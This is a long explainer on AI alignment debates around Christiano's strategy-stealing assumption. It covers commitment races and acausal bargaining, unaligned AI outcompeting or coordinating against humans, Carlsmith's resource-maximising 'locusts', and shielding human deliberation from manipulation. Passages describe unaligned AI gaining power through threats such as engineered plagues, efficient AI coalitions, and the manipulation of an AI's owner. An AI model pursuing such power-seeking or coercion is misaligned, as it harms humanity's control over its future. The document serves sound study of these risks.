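The parties could instead agree on laws against threats. Forethought says it isn't obvious that a legal system that reliably prevented destructive threats would be both stable and acceptable to everyone. The Y-agents, who can get half the world by making threats, have little reason to sign unless someone compensates or forces them. Forethought still recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires some sacrifice.

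Another proposal is to make conflict less destructive. For example, two sides could agree to simulate any war they would otherwise fight and accept the result. Researchers call an arrangement a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every side at least as well off as it would have been otherwise. The two sides don't have to agree on what division would be fair, and in many versions they keep the same demands and bargaining power. This should make the idea easier to accept, but it also means that the Y-agents could still get their half, so the arrangement would prevent the world's destruction without restoring the majority's share.

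### Can people wait before they commit?

The X-agents could also commit never to give in. If the Y-agents know that threats will fail, they gain nothing by making them. But the Y-agents can commit as well, by building a machine that will destroy the world automatically unless they get half. Whoever commits first has the advantage, because the other side then has to choose between giving in and disaster. If both commit without knowing that the other has, the result is disaster.

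This is called a commitment race, and it is a problem for anyone who wants to decide later. People hold flexible influence so that they can change their minds, but a rival can exploit that ability. Christiano mentions such commitments in discussing recklessness, because they can be useful in bargaining but risk sacrificing part of the universe.

The race to commit first may also depend on how much each party has thought rather than on the clock, an ordering people call logical time. Some people think two parties who can't communicate but can predict each other's choices could bargain even from different universes, and call this acausal bargaining. In such a bargain, if you think long enough to predict that the other side is committed to its threat, you may find that your best choice is to give in. If you had resolved before working this out that you would never give in, the other side might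 have predicted your resolve and never made the threat, so learning more can weaken your position.

This is why Dai worried that some decisions can't wait. If he is right, people can't safely put off thinking about these decisions for a generation while AI competes, because the AI would be using up logical time on their behalf.

If only relevant thinking counts, as Finnveden replied, people could delay these decisions as long as they liked, provided they avoided learning anything relevant to them. An AI that thought about agents in other worlds and how best to bargain with them would use up a lot of logical time.

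He saw a difficulty with this, because competition on Earth also involves bargaining. AI that spent years making deals with other AI systems might learn general lessons that also apply to other worlds. He wasn't sure this would be bad, but he suggested that if it was, people could forbid the competing AI from bargaining with other worlds and commit in advance to replacing it with a naive AI that had learned nothing from the competition. The naive AI would be as early in logical time as its makers were when they wrote it.

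Christiano also considers a related possibility, that part of our influence runs through simulated civilisations like ours. He says things could get very weird, but he has no particular reason to think strategy-stealing breaks down in that case.

Finnveden's plan would require people to be careful about what they told the new, naive AI. After thirty years, the Marins would know a good deal about how their own AI had bargained, what threats it had faced and which had worked. They would have to instruct the new AI without revealing any of this.

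## Do human values cost more to pursue than simpler goals?

A rival can outgrow people without threatening anyone, because it has nothing else to spend its resources on. Suppose the humans in Christiano's 99-to-1 world have 99 units of resources and the unaligned AI has one. The AI invests its whole unit in gaining influence over the future. The humans invest a tenth of theirs, or 9.9 units, and spend the rest on things they want now, such as good food, medicine and holidays. The AI has then invested 1 of the 10.9 total units, so it can expect about 9% of the influence instead of 1%.

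The humans could match the AI by giving up the food and the holidays. So they have an equivalent strategy, but it requires them to sacrifice something they care about, while the AI sacrifices nothing.

### Does the loss happen only once?

Christiano thinks this gives the AI a one-time advantage and doesn't change the basic dynamics. He suggests looking only at the part of people's preferences that concerns the long run. On this view, the humans started with 9.9 units in the contest rather than 99, and if those grow as fast as the AI's one unit, the AI's share stays at about 9%.

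This is right if the humans spend only once. But if they spend nine tenths of what they have left a generation later, they will have only 0.99 units for every unit the AI has.

Spending a little every year also adds up. As an illustration, suppose resources earn 5% a year. The AI reinvests everything and grows by 5%, while the humans spend a tenth of their income on themselves and grow by 4.5%. The humans start with 99 times as much as the AI. With continuous compounding, after t years they have

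99 × e^(−0.005t)

times as much. The two sides are equal when t = ln 99 / 0.005, or after about 920 years.

| Years | Humans' share | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% |
| 100 | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| 500 | 89% | 11% |
| 920 | 50% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 0.4% | 99.6% |

If the humans spent nine tenths of their income instead, they would grow by 0.5% a year and the AI would catch up in about a century.

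Growth of 5% a year would probably run into physical limits before year 920, because by then it would have multiplied the AI's resources by about a hundred billion billion. If by year 500 every resource had an owner nobody could dislodge, the humans would keep 89%. Their loss therefore depends on how long the race lasts as well as how much they spend.

People could also limit this to a one-time loss by setting up a fund. If they put 9.9 units into it and reinvested all the income, the fund would keep pace with the AI while they enjoyed everything else. But every later generation would have to leave the fund alone. Dai pointed out that the loss may not be one-time if people's values aren't consistent over time. For example, each generation might want the next one to start saving.

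He also found the claim "too glib" even if the loss happens only once. If people conclude after reflection that they should have cared much more about the long run, they may already have lost much of the universe's potential value. Christiano replied that he does worry about people not understanding or caring about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new opportunities to mess it up.

In the illustration, Christiano's tax on savers would have to take a tenth of reinvested income to slow the AI's growth to 4.5%. The tax would also slow the growth of the humans' fund unless they exempted it.

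Christiano expects most short-term preferences to be compatible with defence and with gathering resources, so he doesn't think these complications will matter much in practice, though he isn't confident. Protecting people can require a large sacrifice if it means cutting them off from one another.

### Scruples

People also care about how they get their resources. Suppose the most profitable way to run a factory is to lie to its customers and work its staff to exhaustion. Owners who refuse will grow more slowly than a rival who does it. If they copy the rival, they keep their market share but do things they think are wrong. An AI that only maximizes paperclips doesn't face this choice. Christiano thinks strong preferences of this kind probably do break the strategy-stealing assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous.

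Dai gives a more extreme case. The best way for an AI to gain resources might be to run enormous numbers of "suffering subroutines", parts of a computer program that can suffer. People with aligned AI could run them too, but many would rather lose than do so. Dai adds that the AI might choose this method because people wouldn't copy it. Christiano replies that he is unsure whether this is possible. It would require programs that can suffer, and those programs would have to work better than ones that can't.

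Carlsmith discusses several such disadvantages in his 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?". An agent may have absolute rules against lying or stealing. It may spend resources making sure that its successors share its values, while a rival doesn't care what its successors value. A rival may also save time by never asking whether its methods cause suffering, even if the answer would horrify it.

Carlsmith thinks there is little evidence that decent methods are also the most effective. Liberal societies have done well against dictatorships, but that record covers roughly a hundred years and only a few of the possible political systems, and it comes from a world in which every society depended on human workers. A government that needs its citizens' labour has a reason to keep them healthy and fairly content, and that reason may disappear once machines do the work.

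However, someone in Carlsmith's audience pointed out that a bad agent may also have rules and attachments that constrain it. An AI that loved old buildings, for instance, might refuse to clear a city for solar panels. Carlsmith agreed that his argument was "a little cheat-sy", because he could choose whichever rival had the advantage. But a single rival with that advantage is enough for people to lose, if it arises and nobody stops it.

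### Goals that are easy to combine

Agents with simple goals may also find it easier to work together. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples, and they control equal resources. They could agree to build a single new AI that maximises the total number of paperclips and staples. After that, neither would have to guard its factories against the other or argue about how to use the profits.

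The Marins couldn't do this with a neighbouring family, because neither family knows what it wants. They could run a port together, but they would need rules for what to do with the money and some way to enforce those rules. Christiano worries that unaligned AI systems could form a very efficient coalition this way, and that humans couldn't form 99 others to match it.

In a talk published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), AI researcher Beren Millidge describes how large the advantage could be. He asks why the ancient Egyptians didn't conquer the world, since conquered land pays for more troops, which can conquer more land. He answers that a pharaoh has to rely on other people. His general may try to replace him, and his tax collectors may keep the taxes. An AI could send a copy of itself instead. AI systems might also read each other's internal states, which would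 make it much harder for one of them to cheat.

Christiano suggests several ways for humans to keep up:

- They can hold a lottery. If ten groups pool their resources and one of them wins everything, each still expects a tenth, and nobody has to govern the pool jointly. They can schedule the draw far in the future, become wiser in the meantime, and bargain over what the winner should do before anyone knows who it will be.
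- They can run a venture together, divide the proceeds fairly and negotiate about their use later.
- They can govern shared resources by voting, for example by letting a vote overrule certain uses. They can also put different systems in charge of different decisions or rely on someone they all trust.

He thinks these solutions are good enough that coordination won't be a big problem. He notes that they work much better among people who expect to have similar preferences, or who at least trust each other not to demand concessions by threatening something terrible.

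A lottery also requires nine of the ten groups to accept, after the draw, that they get nothing except what the winner agreed to give them. Dai's doubts about whether coordination is easy apply to these remedies, and even small differences in coordination matter. If the merged AI systems' annual growth were half a percentage point higher because they were better organised, they would catch up with the humans in the same 920 years.

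### Carlsmith's locusts

Carlsmith doesn't think human workers can compete with advanced AI in the long run. But human values might still be competitive if AI did the work in service of those values.

He argues that good values could be at a disadvantage because of their content, even if developers solved the technical problem of alignment.

His main example is the "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose a group of locusts and a group of humans are both spreading through space, and either group can reach the next galaxy 1% faster by burning up most of the current one. The locusts do this, but the humans don't want to because they want to use the galaxy. Even a paperclip maximiser would rather turn it into paperclips.

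A bargain would work with the paperclip maximiser but not with the locusts. As in Dai's race for a galaxy, the humans and the paperclip maximiser would both gain by agreeing to slow down. The locusts have no reason to agree, because racing is what they want to do. Similarly, two ordinary rivals in an arms race would rather spend less on weapons, but Carlsmith's locusts like building them. For this reason, he considers failures of strategy-stealing harder to deal with than ordinary waste. He is fairly optimistic that better technology for making and keeping agreements would reduce ordinary waste.

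Over such distances, a small difference in speed makes a large difference in arrival time. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy to ours, is about 2.5 million light-years away. If both sides travelled at nearly the speed of light but the locusts were 1% faster, the locusts would arrive about 25,000 years earlier. The humans could make up for this by leaving first, but then they would have little time to decide what they wanted.

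The example depends on physics that nobody knows well. If ships can reach almost their top speed with few resources, burning a galaxy gains nothing and the locusts have no advantage. It also matters whether settled places can defend themselves. One commenter on the talk, who thought they probably could, guessed that leaving the locusts completely free would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%. But easy defence protects whoever arrives first, and the same commenter noted that a race to launch probes could put people who want to reflect at a disadvantage.

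It is also unclear where locusts would come from. Hardly anyone would deliberately build an agent that wanted only to expand, but an agent could gradually become more like that. A company might start growing to serve its customers and end up valuing growth for its own sake, and if such companies outgrow the rest, the change will spread. Another audience member suggested that people would have to deal with half-locusts long before they met a complete one. Carlsmith thought the same measures would apply to both.

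### Stopping locusts, and the price of stopping them

The usual proposal is to prevent such agents from arising, or to stop them before they become too powerful. In Forethought's podcast interview *consciousness and competition*, Carlsmith says this might be manageable if people agree to it before any powerful locusts exist. Governments could ban people from creating AI with locust-like goals, and could also limit reproduction, military spending, technological progress or the settlement of space.

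Carlsmith finds these measures frightening, though he thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of them. He compares them to Cronus, in the Greek myth, eating his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

Such controls could turn out worse than the best version, which their advocates usually imagine. They might be run incompetently, or they might protect those already in power, as guilds and monopolies do. They might also end the experiment and learning that people need to find out what they want. Even a well-meant ban on rapid growth would have to distinguish destructive expansion from the growth of an ambitious hospital company.

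The controls may also fail. They would have to work on groups inside a society as well as on whole societies, and keep working as circumstances changed. A peaceful civilisation that had limited its own growth could still lose to aliens that hadn't. Carlsmith accepts this, but guesses that life is so rare that people may never meet aliens.

How much control is worth accepting depends partly on how bad a world of locusts would be. The locusts would have to be highly intelligent to build good spaceships and outwit each other. They would be conscious if consciousness comes with that kind of intelligence, and their world might be as varied as an ecosystem. Carlsmith mentions these possibilities because he doesn't want to undersell such a world. He still thinks completely unrestrained competition could be really bad, and that the chance of this is high enough that people shouldn't simply allow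 it.

### Could competition favour decent values?

Millidge is more hopeful than Carlsmith about competition. He points out that plankton have competed fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean without any single kind replacing all the others. When one species becomes very common, others gain by evolving ways to exploit or resist it, so its advantage shrinks. Locusts might meet similar resistance.

He also argues that competition produced many of the values people hope to protect. A group whose members help each other can beat individuals who fight alone. Affection helps hold a group together, and anger leads people to punish cheats. Later, societies turned such habits into ideas like honour and justice. AI systems that compete under similar conditions might develop similar values.

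Millidge says this works only if the competitors have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain its strongest member, and if they can gain from trade, communicate, and remember who cheated. Their computing power must also be limited. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out every case in which stealing would pay. An AI that could work this out might cooperate almost all the time without any attachment to honesty.

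He isn't sure that AI will meet these conditions. Some systems may be much stronger than the rest, and merged systems would no longer need to cooperate as separate agents do. Even if AI systems treat each other well, they may not treat humans well. The argument is strongest where people remain powerful enough to be useful partners.

Carlsmith gives another reason for caution in the Forethought interview. In his analogy, small fish create middle-sized fish, which then eat the small fish. The middle-sized fish are glad this happened, but they shouldn't conclude that creating big fish is a good idea. Similarly, competition may have produced human values, but it could still replace them.

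A narrower reply concerns competition between states. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI used evolutionary game theory to argue that competition can settle into stable patterns that preserve citizens' welfare under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete. This result doesn't show that competition among thousands of companies and AI systems would do the same.

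### Does the competition between values ever end?

Strategy-stealing depends on people being able to compete for resources now and use them later, so at some point the competition has to stop shaping what the winners value.

This could happen if one AI system got so far ahead that nobody could challenge it. Its values, whatever they were, would then decide the outcome. It could also happen with many systems, if each could build successors that shared its values exactly. The systems would still compete, but the mixture of values would stay the same. People with aligned AI could gather resources for a thousand years and then use them as they wished.

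But copying values exactly may be difficult or expensive. Suppose each generation of AI has a 99% chance of passing on its users' values intact. After a hundred generations, the values have only about a 37% chance of having survived. Better checks might raise the chance per generation to 99.9%, and the chance after a hundred generations to about 90%. But if the checks used up a tenth of the system's income, it would grow at 4.5% while a rival that skipped them grew at 5%. The rival's descendants would eventually own most of the resources, whatever their values were.

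A paperclip maximiser would have the same difficulty, because it also needs successors that want paperclips. Continuing competition would therefore hurt any agent with a definite goal and favour agents that would accept descendants with almost any goal. It would make people unlikely to get exactly the future they wanted, but it would also make a universe full of paperclips less likely.

AI has some advantages over humans here. It doesn't die of old age, and it may be able to keep a written goal unchanged while it improves everything else. But present AI systems don't have their goals written down in one place, and labelling a goal inside a program doesn't guarantee that the label will keep its meaning. Distance also makes it harder to check whether an AI's goals have changed. A message to the nearest star system takes over four years to arrive, so an AI there would have to make most of its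 decisions alone. Millidge thinks the rate at which the values of distant copies diverge will limit how large a civilisation with a single set of values can become.

A single world government might not end the competition either. Its departments could compete for money and staff, and those that cared most about their own growth might get the most of both. If the government suppressed all this rivalry, it might become too rigid to correct its mistakes.

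Even then, the values people start with could have lasting effects. Living things have competed for hundreds of millions of years, yet animals today have features they inherited from distant ancestors. Competition can have many stable outcomes, and the starting point helps determine which one it reaches. People who expect competition to continue might therefore try to create AI whose descendants they would be glad to see flourish. They would have to decide early in the competition what kind of successors they want, which leaves less time for deliberation than Christiano hoped to give them.

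## Why must deliberation be protected while it is going on?

An AI that waits for instructions depends on the people who will eventually give them. If the competition changes those people, it also changes what the AI does with everything it has gathered.

Christiano uses himself as the example. Suppose an aligned AI's goal is to do "whatever Paul wants." Paul is still making up his mind, so the AI has to follow him when his wishes change. This gives other people a way to take its resources without fighting it:

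1. The AI gathers resources for Paul, to use however he decides.
2. Someone changes what Paul wants, so that he now wants what they want.
3. The AI finds out what Paul wants and does it. Nobody has hacked it, and it is still trying to serve him.
4. The resources go to the other person's ends.
5. An inspector later asks Paul whether the AI has served him well, and he says yes.

If someone's values are corrupted during deliberation, a check at the end won't catch it, because that person will judge the result by the corrupted values. When a thief empties your bank account, you usually notice because you still want the money, but Paul no longer has the values that would lead him to object.

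Suppose a rival wants the Marins' port. A friendly adviser spends six years persuading the family, one member at a time, to give it to a foundation, which the rival runs. The family votes to do so, and their AI carries out the vote. An auditor would find the accounts correct and every Marin pleased. The family would have objected six years earlier, but the auditor can't interview them as they were then.

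An AI that serves preferences-on-reflection could refuse if it knew about the trick and could work out what the family would have concluded without it. But Dai, commenting on Christiano's essay, took the proposal to mean that the AI learns from real people how they want to deliberate. If so, an adviser who changed the Marins' ideas about whom to trust would also have changed the standard the AI uses to judge their thinking. It is safer for the AI to stop the adviser early, while the Marins would still object to being influenced this way.

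The AI also can't solve the problem by holding the family to what they wanted in year one. That would keep the rival out, but it would also lock in opinions that thirty years of deliberation were supposed to improve.

The better the AI competes, the more tempting its owners become as targets. If the Marins have a million dollars, a 1% chance of talking them out of half of it justifies spending up to $5,000 on the attempt. If the AI turns the million into a billion, the Marins may be no harder to fool, but the same 1% chance now justifies spending up to $5 million.

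### The body and the mind

One of the two weaknesses Christiano lists is what he calls human fragility. People can die, and they may need to survive to work out what they want and tell their AI. An AI that only cares about paperclips can therefore gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems people depend on.

The instruction "do what Paul wants" is short only while Paul is alive to consult. If he died before deciding, his AI would have to guess what he wanted from his letters and recordings. A paperclip maximiser's goal doesn't depend on keeping anyone alive, which gives it an advantage. Christiano notes that machines could instead be at a disadvantage, because they depend on a lot of complex infrastructure, which might turn out to be more of a liability than people's dependence on ecosystems.

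The other weakness is "persuasion as fragility", meaning that an attacker can change Paul's mind without killing him. This is easier to defend against in one respect, because people can stop talking to each other except in tightly controlled settings. But Christiano thinks people may not be willing to do this. They might be fairly happy to live somewhere physically isolated from anything scary, whereas losing contact with other people would be a much greater sacrifice.

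Completely isolating people to protect their deliberation would make them lonely and also take away much of what deliberation consists of. People learn from others who have had different experiences, hear arguments from those who take them seriously, and settle their disagreements by talking. Contact with others also helps keep them sane. A shelter can protect the Marins' bodies without making them think any worse, but if the daughter never speaks to a doctor or a patient, she will find it hard to decide whether she should build hospitals.

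### Stopping the competition

In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano considers two people, Alice and Bob, who are competing but would also like to work out what they want. They can stop competing while they think, compete now and think later, or do both at once but keep them separate.

Stopping is the simplest option, but Alice and Bob would have to give up both fighting and any economic development that could give one of them an advantage later. If Bob builds factories during the truce, Alice will be weaker when it ends. A pause can also change the balance of power, for example by making armies or AI less valuable, so whoever has more of these will probably prefer some other arrangement. Christiano is open to pausing, but thinks it is uncertain and distant enough that people probably need something else in the meantime.

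People tried to slow part of the competition in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of companies developing the most advanced AI signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other in September.

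The slowdown that followed was much smaller than the pause Alice and Bob would need. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reported that Amodei considers stopping development altogether neither feasible nor desirable, because he doesn't want authoritarian states to develop advanced AI first.

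A pause also has to be visible to rivals, because Bob can't safely stop just because Alice says she has. A critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date for pretraining or would see when it began. This doesn't show that the delay was fake, and the author believed that something had been moved.

A leader may sometimes be able to slow down without every rival agreeing to do the same. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated that Chinese developers were six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them so closely. When the leader slows down, its followers have less to learn from. The article concluded that America could probably slow down without losing its lead, although limits on computing would reduce that lead. This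 is encouraging for a leader whose rivals depend on its work, but it would help Alice and Bob less if they were level and working independently.

Even a successful slowdown of this kind would mostly give safety researchers more time, and other competition would continue. Ten years of deliberation is also more than eighty times as long as Anthropic's six weeks.

### Thinking afterwards

Alice and Bob could instead compete now and deliberate afterward, or leave the deliberation to their descendants. This doesn't require an agreement, but it works only if whoever is left at the end can still judge the questions Alice and Bob would have wanted to judge.

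Christiano thinks competition pushes people to become good at winning fights, to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first, and to adopt the ideologies that spread best. Suppose Alice wants to cure diseases and goes into the weapons business to pay for it. To win contracts, she hires ruthless people and learns to think as they do. After twenty years, she may sincerely conclude that weapons matter more than medicine. Her values would have changed because of what she had to do to win, without anyone setting out to manipulate her.

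Alice would also change in twenty years of quiet thinking, but those changes would come from learning things and talking to people she trusts, rather than from what helped her sell weapons.

### Keeping the two apart

The remaining option is to decouple deliberation from competition. Alice and Bob leave the competing to aligned AI while they deliberate, and eventually their own efforts would add so little to the competition that they could ignore it.

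For this to work, the AI also has to protect its owner from the effects of the struggle. If Alice can only compete by giving power to an unaligned AI, she ends up competing with that AI too. Christiano thinks that in the worst case, people would have little control over how their society's values changed and would end up pursuing whatever goals the most capable AI systems typically pursue.

Some people would also oppose decoupling. People who can afford a lot of advertising, or whose views sound best in shouting matches, benefit when opinions are shaped that way. They could use these advantages to block decoupling, since it would take the advantages away. People who care only that something from Earth spreads through the universe might also prefer to let competition shape everyone's values. So although Christiano thinks decoupling is broadly desirable, he doesn't expect it to be free of political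 conflict.

Persuasion is harder to deal with, because people use it both to deliberate and to compete. Alice and Bob have to talk if they are going to learn from each other and reach an agreement. But each can also gain by leaving out inconvenient facts, making misleading statements or playing on the other's fears. If Bob thinks Alice will soon be clever enough to manipulate him, he has a reason to become cleverer first, although he would rather take that slowly. He might even hand the job to an AI he doesn't trust. In a larger community, people can also exploit the rules of discussion and compete for everyone's attention.

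Christiano doubts that aligning AI solves this, and isn't sure there is any clean solution. Alice and Bob could deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time, but then they couldn't really learn from each other. They could agree not to race ahead and not to use certain kinds of manipulation. They would have to do so fairly early, before they began to suspect each other of rigging the agreement, and they would need some way to distinguish manipulation from honest argument.

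If Alice and Bob separate, they may find it hard to reunite. Bob could have decided to become Alice's enemy while he was away, and she might have no way of knowing. Christiano suggests that each could share details of their history with the other, or join a new community created for this purpose, whose origins everyone trusts. He calls these approaches exotic and expects the process to be messy. One reader worried that small groups with a lot of mutual trust might keep deliberating well but be unable to convince outsiders of what they had learned.

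### Knowing who has won

Competition can affect deliberation even if nobody tries to persuade anyone. Suppose Alice and Bob are competing for resources and are equally likely to win. The winner will get 90 units and the loser 10. Extra resources matter less to people who already have a lot, so let x units be worth √x to either of them.

If they agree in advance to share equally, each gets 50 units, worth about 7.1. If they take their chances, each can expect

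½√90 + ½√10 ≈ 6.3

so both prefer to share. But they are talking slowly, and the competition isn't slow. Before they have agreed on anything, Alice learns that she has won. Sharing would now reduce what she has from about 9.5 to 7.1. She may still be generous, but Bob now depends on her generosity.

The example assumes that extra resources become less valuable as people get more of them. If every unit were worth the same, both arrangements would be worth 50 on average and neither person would need insurance. They might still want a promise that the winner would treat the loser decently. Christiano has in mind an agreement to treat each other with respect, which both would have made before they knew the outcome and can't make in the same way afterwards.

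They could hurry, but a precise agreement is difficult to reach quickly, and hurrying could take them far from the kind of deliberation they wanted. Christiano has some other suggestions, which he calls "pretty weird":

- Alice and Bob could agree to isolate themselves so that neither learns the result until they have reached a fuller agreement.
- They could agree that, long after the competition is over, they will divide the resources according to a very accurate prediction of what they would have agreed to if they had never seen the result.
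- Once Alice had won and technology had advanced a great deal, she could simulate a world in which Bob had won. Bob, in his world, would be simulating her to decide how kind to be. If this was done carefully enough, Alice couldn't tell whether she had really won or was part of Bob's simulation, and the two could negotiate from ignorance again.

He says he has no real story about how to cope with this problem, though he worries about it less than about persuasion.

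Staying ignorant also conflicts with staying in control. The Marins' AI is supposed to show them what they own so that they can correct the AI. If it hides how the competition is going, they can't easily tell whether it is losing or stealing their money. If it reveals this, they learn how much bargaining power they have. They could perhaps appoint an auditor who sees the accounts and reports only whether the AI has misbehaved, but they would have to trust the auditor.

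The arrangement that uses a prediction also needs a way to hold the winner to it, because Alice would have to give up 40 units to keep to it. Any deal made through an obedient AI needs the same kind of enforcement.

### How long must protection last?

Christiano expects the economy to grow explosively within 50 to 100 years of 2021, and perhaps much sooner, but he hopes that people will change slowly. He points out that the kinds of moral change we know and trust come from many people thinking and talking, making small changes to their customs and raising new generations. Even if technology could make people much smarter, he would want them to take that step slowly.

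Deliberating for longer gives people a better chance to think well, but it also increases the risk that someone else will interfere. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone permanently captures the Marins' deliberation, the chance is about 10% over ten years and 26% over thirty.

Over thirty years, some of the Marins will die and their grandchildren will take over. Christiano doesn't consider this a serious failure by itself, because his own values come from many generations that each gave way to the next. He is somewhat more worried about stranger changes, such as genetic engineering that alters what people want.

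Finnveden asked how deliberation would fit with settling space. Unrestrained competitors would probably launch ships as fast as they could to claim the stars before others did. Some crews would then travel too far to ever communicate with Earth again, so humanity couldn't finish deliberating together.

Christiano first answered that there would be plenty of time. He thought minds running on mature technology could work something like a million times faster than biological ones, while settling space would take decades or millennia. At that speed, a mind could do thirty years of thinking in about 16 minutes.

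Finnveden pointed out that this doesn't help if biological humans are an important part of the deliberation, as Christiano's essay suggested they are. If the Marins take thirty years to decide, minds that run a million times faster will have had the equivalent of thirty million years. Christiano agreed that biological deliberation is so slow that it would have to happen late.

Little would be lost by waiting if nobody else took advantage of it. Christiano estimated that each year of delay in settling space loses about a billionth of the future's value, so thirty years would lose about thirty billionths. People would hurry because of their rivals, particularly if whoever reached a star first got to keep it. Christiano thought the world would probably abandon that rule before settlement began.

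Finnveden also suggested ways to launch before deciding. People could send digital copies of themselves, or of everyone they might want to consult, on every ship. Or the ships could leave without instructions and later obey a message signed with a secret code. If a ship leaves at 99% of the speed of light and the message follows thirty years later, the message catches up about 3,000 years after it was sent. That is short compared with a journey to another galaxy, and a ship that had already arrived could wait for the message.

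Christiano was broadly optimistic about all of these options, though he doubted that people would need to send instructions afterwards. He preferred that people buy a share of every ship and put a delegate they trust on board. His main concern about signed messages was the same danger as in capturing Paul: anyone who gained control of the people at home would also control their ships.

By the end of the exchange, he was much less sure that biological people would have even the ten years to a generation he had imagined. He expected strong global coordination before anyone settled space, but didn't know whether there would be enough time for biological deliberation to matter. He was more concerned about destructive technologies that would require strong coordination long before anyone left the solar system.

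### Storing people, or predicting them

If people can't stay safe for long enough, an AI could put some of them in cold storage and revive them later. Christiano thinks this is workable but almost certainly won't be necessary, and that most people would be very unhappy with a world where it was.

Storage would fix the main defect of thinking afterwards, since people who sleep through the competition don't spend those years becoming better at fighting, but they don't spend them deliberating either. When the Marins wake up, they still have to make their decision, in a world they don't understand and perhaps under the protection of a neighbour who now owns nearly everything. They would need to be shielded from persuasion just when they had the most to learn from others.

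An AI could instead predict what people would conclude, so that nobody has to wait for them. Rice distinguished such a prediction from a person's actual reflection. If the Marins themselves think for thirty years, someone has thirty years to mislead them. A prediction could take minutes, and the AI could base it on records from before any rival had reached the Marins.

But then a rival could attack the records or the AI. Nobody could fully check the prediction without the family going through the thirty years of deliberation it was meant to replace. As a partial test, the AI could predict what the Marins would think in a year, keep the prediction sealed until then, and compare it with what they actually thought. A match would be reassuring, but small errors over one year might become large ones over thirty.

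It also isn't clear whom the AI should predict. Dai asked whether the imagined human in Christiano's proposal was the user deciding what they wanted, an overseer judging what the user would want, or only a metaphor for a process that might not be recognisably human. The answer could change the result, because an imagined daughter might build hospitals, while an imagined trustee acting on her behalf might keep the money in safe investments.

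Christiano considers a future in which AI only has to think about what humans would want, without deferring to any flesh-and-blood humans. He describes it as people packing up and continuing their story inside a simulation. He doesn't expect to do this himself until everyone is ready, many years after it first becomes possible.

The simulated or predicted Marins would still need to learn about the world and hear each other's arguments. The AI would have to choose which facts and arguments to show them, and a bad choice could mislead them as thoroughly as the rival's friendly adviser could.

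## Can an AI filter out manipulation without cutting off honest argument?

The Marins' AI could keep out the friendly adviser by blocking everyone, but that would also block the doctor the daughter needs to hear from. The Marins need an AI that stops manipulation and lets arguments through.

Christiano concedes that alignment doesn't guarantee this. An AI can try its best to do what the Marins want and still be unable to tell whether a particular conversation is helping them think or manipulating them.

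### Values that are easy to argue for

Christiano's list of ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail includes asymmetric persuasion, in which some values are easier to argue for than others. If every group were equally persuasive, persuasion would do less damage to the assumption, because people could win converts as fast as an unaligned AI did and the gains and losses would roughly cancel out.

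Suppose the case for a children's hospital moves most listeners in a minute, while the case for a nature reserve takes an evening to explain and requires some knowledge of beetles. The son, who wants the reserve, can hire a speechwriter as good as his sister's and talk to as many people as she does, but he can't use her message because it argues for the hospital.

Small differences in persuasiveness can add up quickly. Suppose 1% of people hold view Y, the rest hold view X, and everyone has ten serious conversations a year with people picked at random. When holders of the two views talk, the X-holder switches 3% of the time and the Y-holder switches 1% of the time. The ratio of Y-holders to X-holders then grows by about 22% a year, and the two groups are equal in size after about 23 years, which is within the thirty years the Marins planned to deliberate.

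This isn't necessarily bad. If Y spreads because the evidence supports it, people are learning. If it spreads because it is catchy or frightening, they aren't, but the numbers could be the same in both cases.

As Finnveden noted, values that are easy to argue for are an advantage only where human opinion matters. Under decoupling it does matter, because people make the final decisions. An unaligned AI can also argue for any popular cause that would give it control of the Marins' port, instead of arguing for paperclips.

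### Can a defender see what an attacker sees?

Dai and Christiano discussed this in 2021, in the comments on Christiano's story about a future in which AI goes wrong. Dai asked how people in that world would avoid hostile messages, other than by retreating into a bubble with people and AI they trusted. Christiano answered that he would ignore most strangers, and that automated systems would usually look at a message before he did. They would tell him its intended effect so he could decide whether to read it and how to respond.

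He argued that recognising a harmful message takes about as much sophistication as producing one:

1. An attacker's AI drafts a thousand letters to Paul and predicts what he would do after reading each.
2. It sends the letter most likely to make him do something he wouldn't endorse.
3. Paul's AI is equally capable, so it reads the letter and makes the same prediction.
4. It can then warn him or hold the letter back.

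If the letter contains a false claim, the AI can explain the error. If it contains a threat, the AI can help Paul follow whatever policy he has for dealing with threats.

Christiano also described a simple case in which the attack fails completely. Paul's AI tries to estimate what Paul would conclude after ideal deliberation. It can't observe that, so it makes its best guess from what he actually concludes. If the AI has all the attacker's information, the attacker can't push this guess in a direction it can predict.

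For example, suppose the AI thinks there is a 30% chance that Paul would, after ideal deliberation, give his money to a certain church. If he would, there is an 80% chance that he says so when asked. If he wouldn't, there is still a 20% chance that he says yes. After a yes, the AI's estimate rises to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%

Now the church sends a letter so effective that Paul says yes 95% of the time in either case. If his AI accounts for this, his yes is no evidence of what he would really want, so its estimate stays at 30% even though the letter has converted him.

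However, the AI protected Paul's money by ceasing to believe him. Christiano acknowledged that deferring to someone is quite different from treating their judgement as evidence. A corrigible AI would presumably hand over the money when Paul told it to, so it would have to deal with the letter before he read it.

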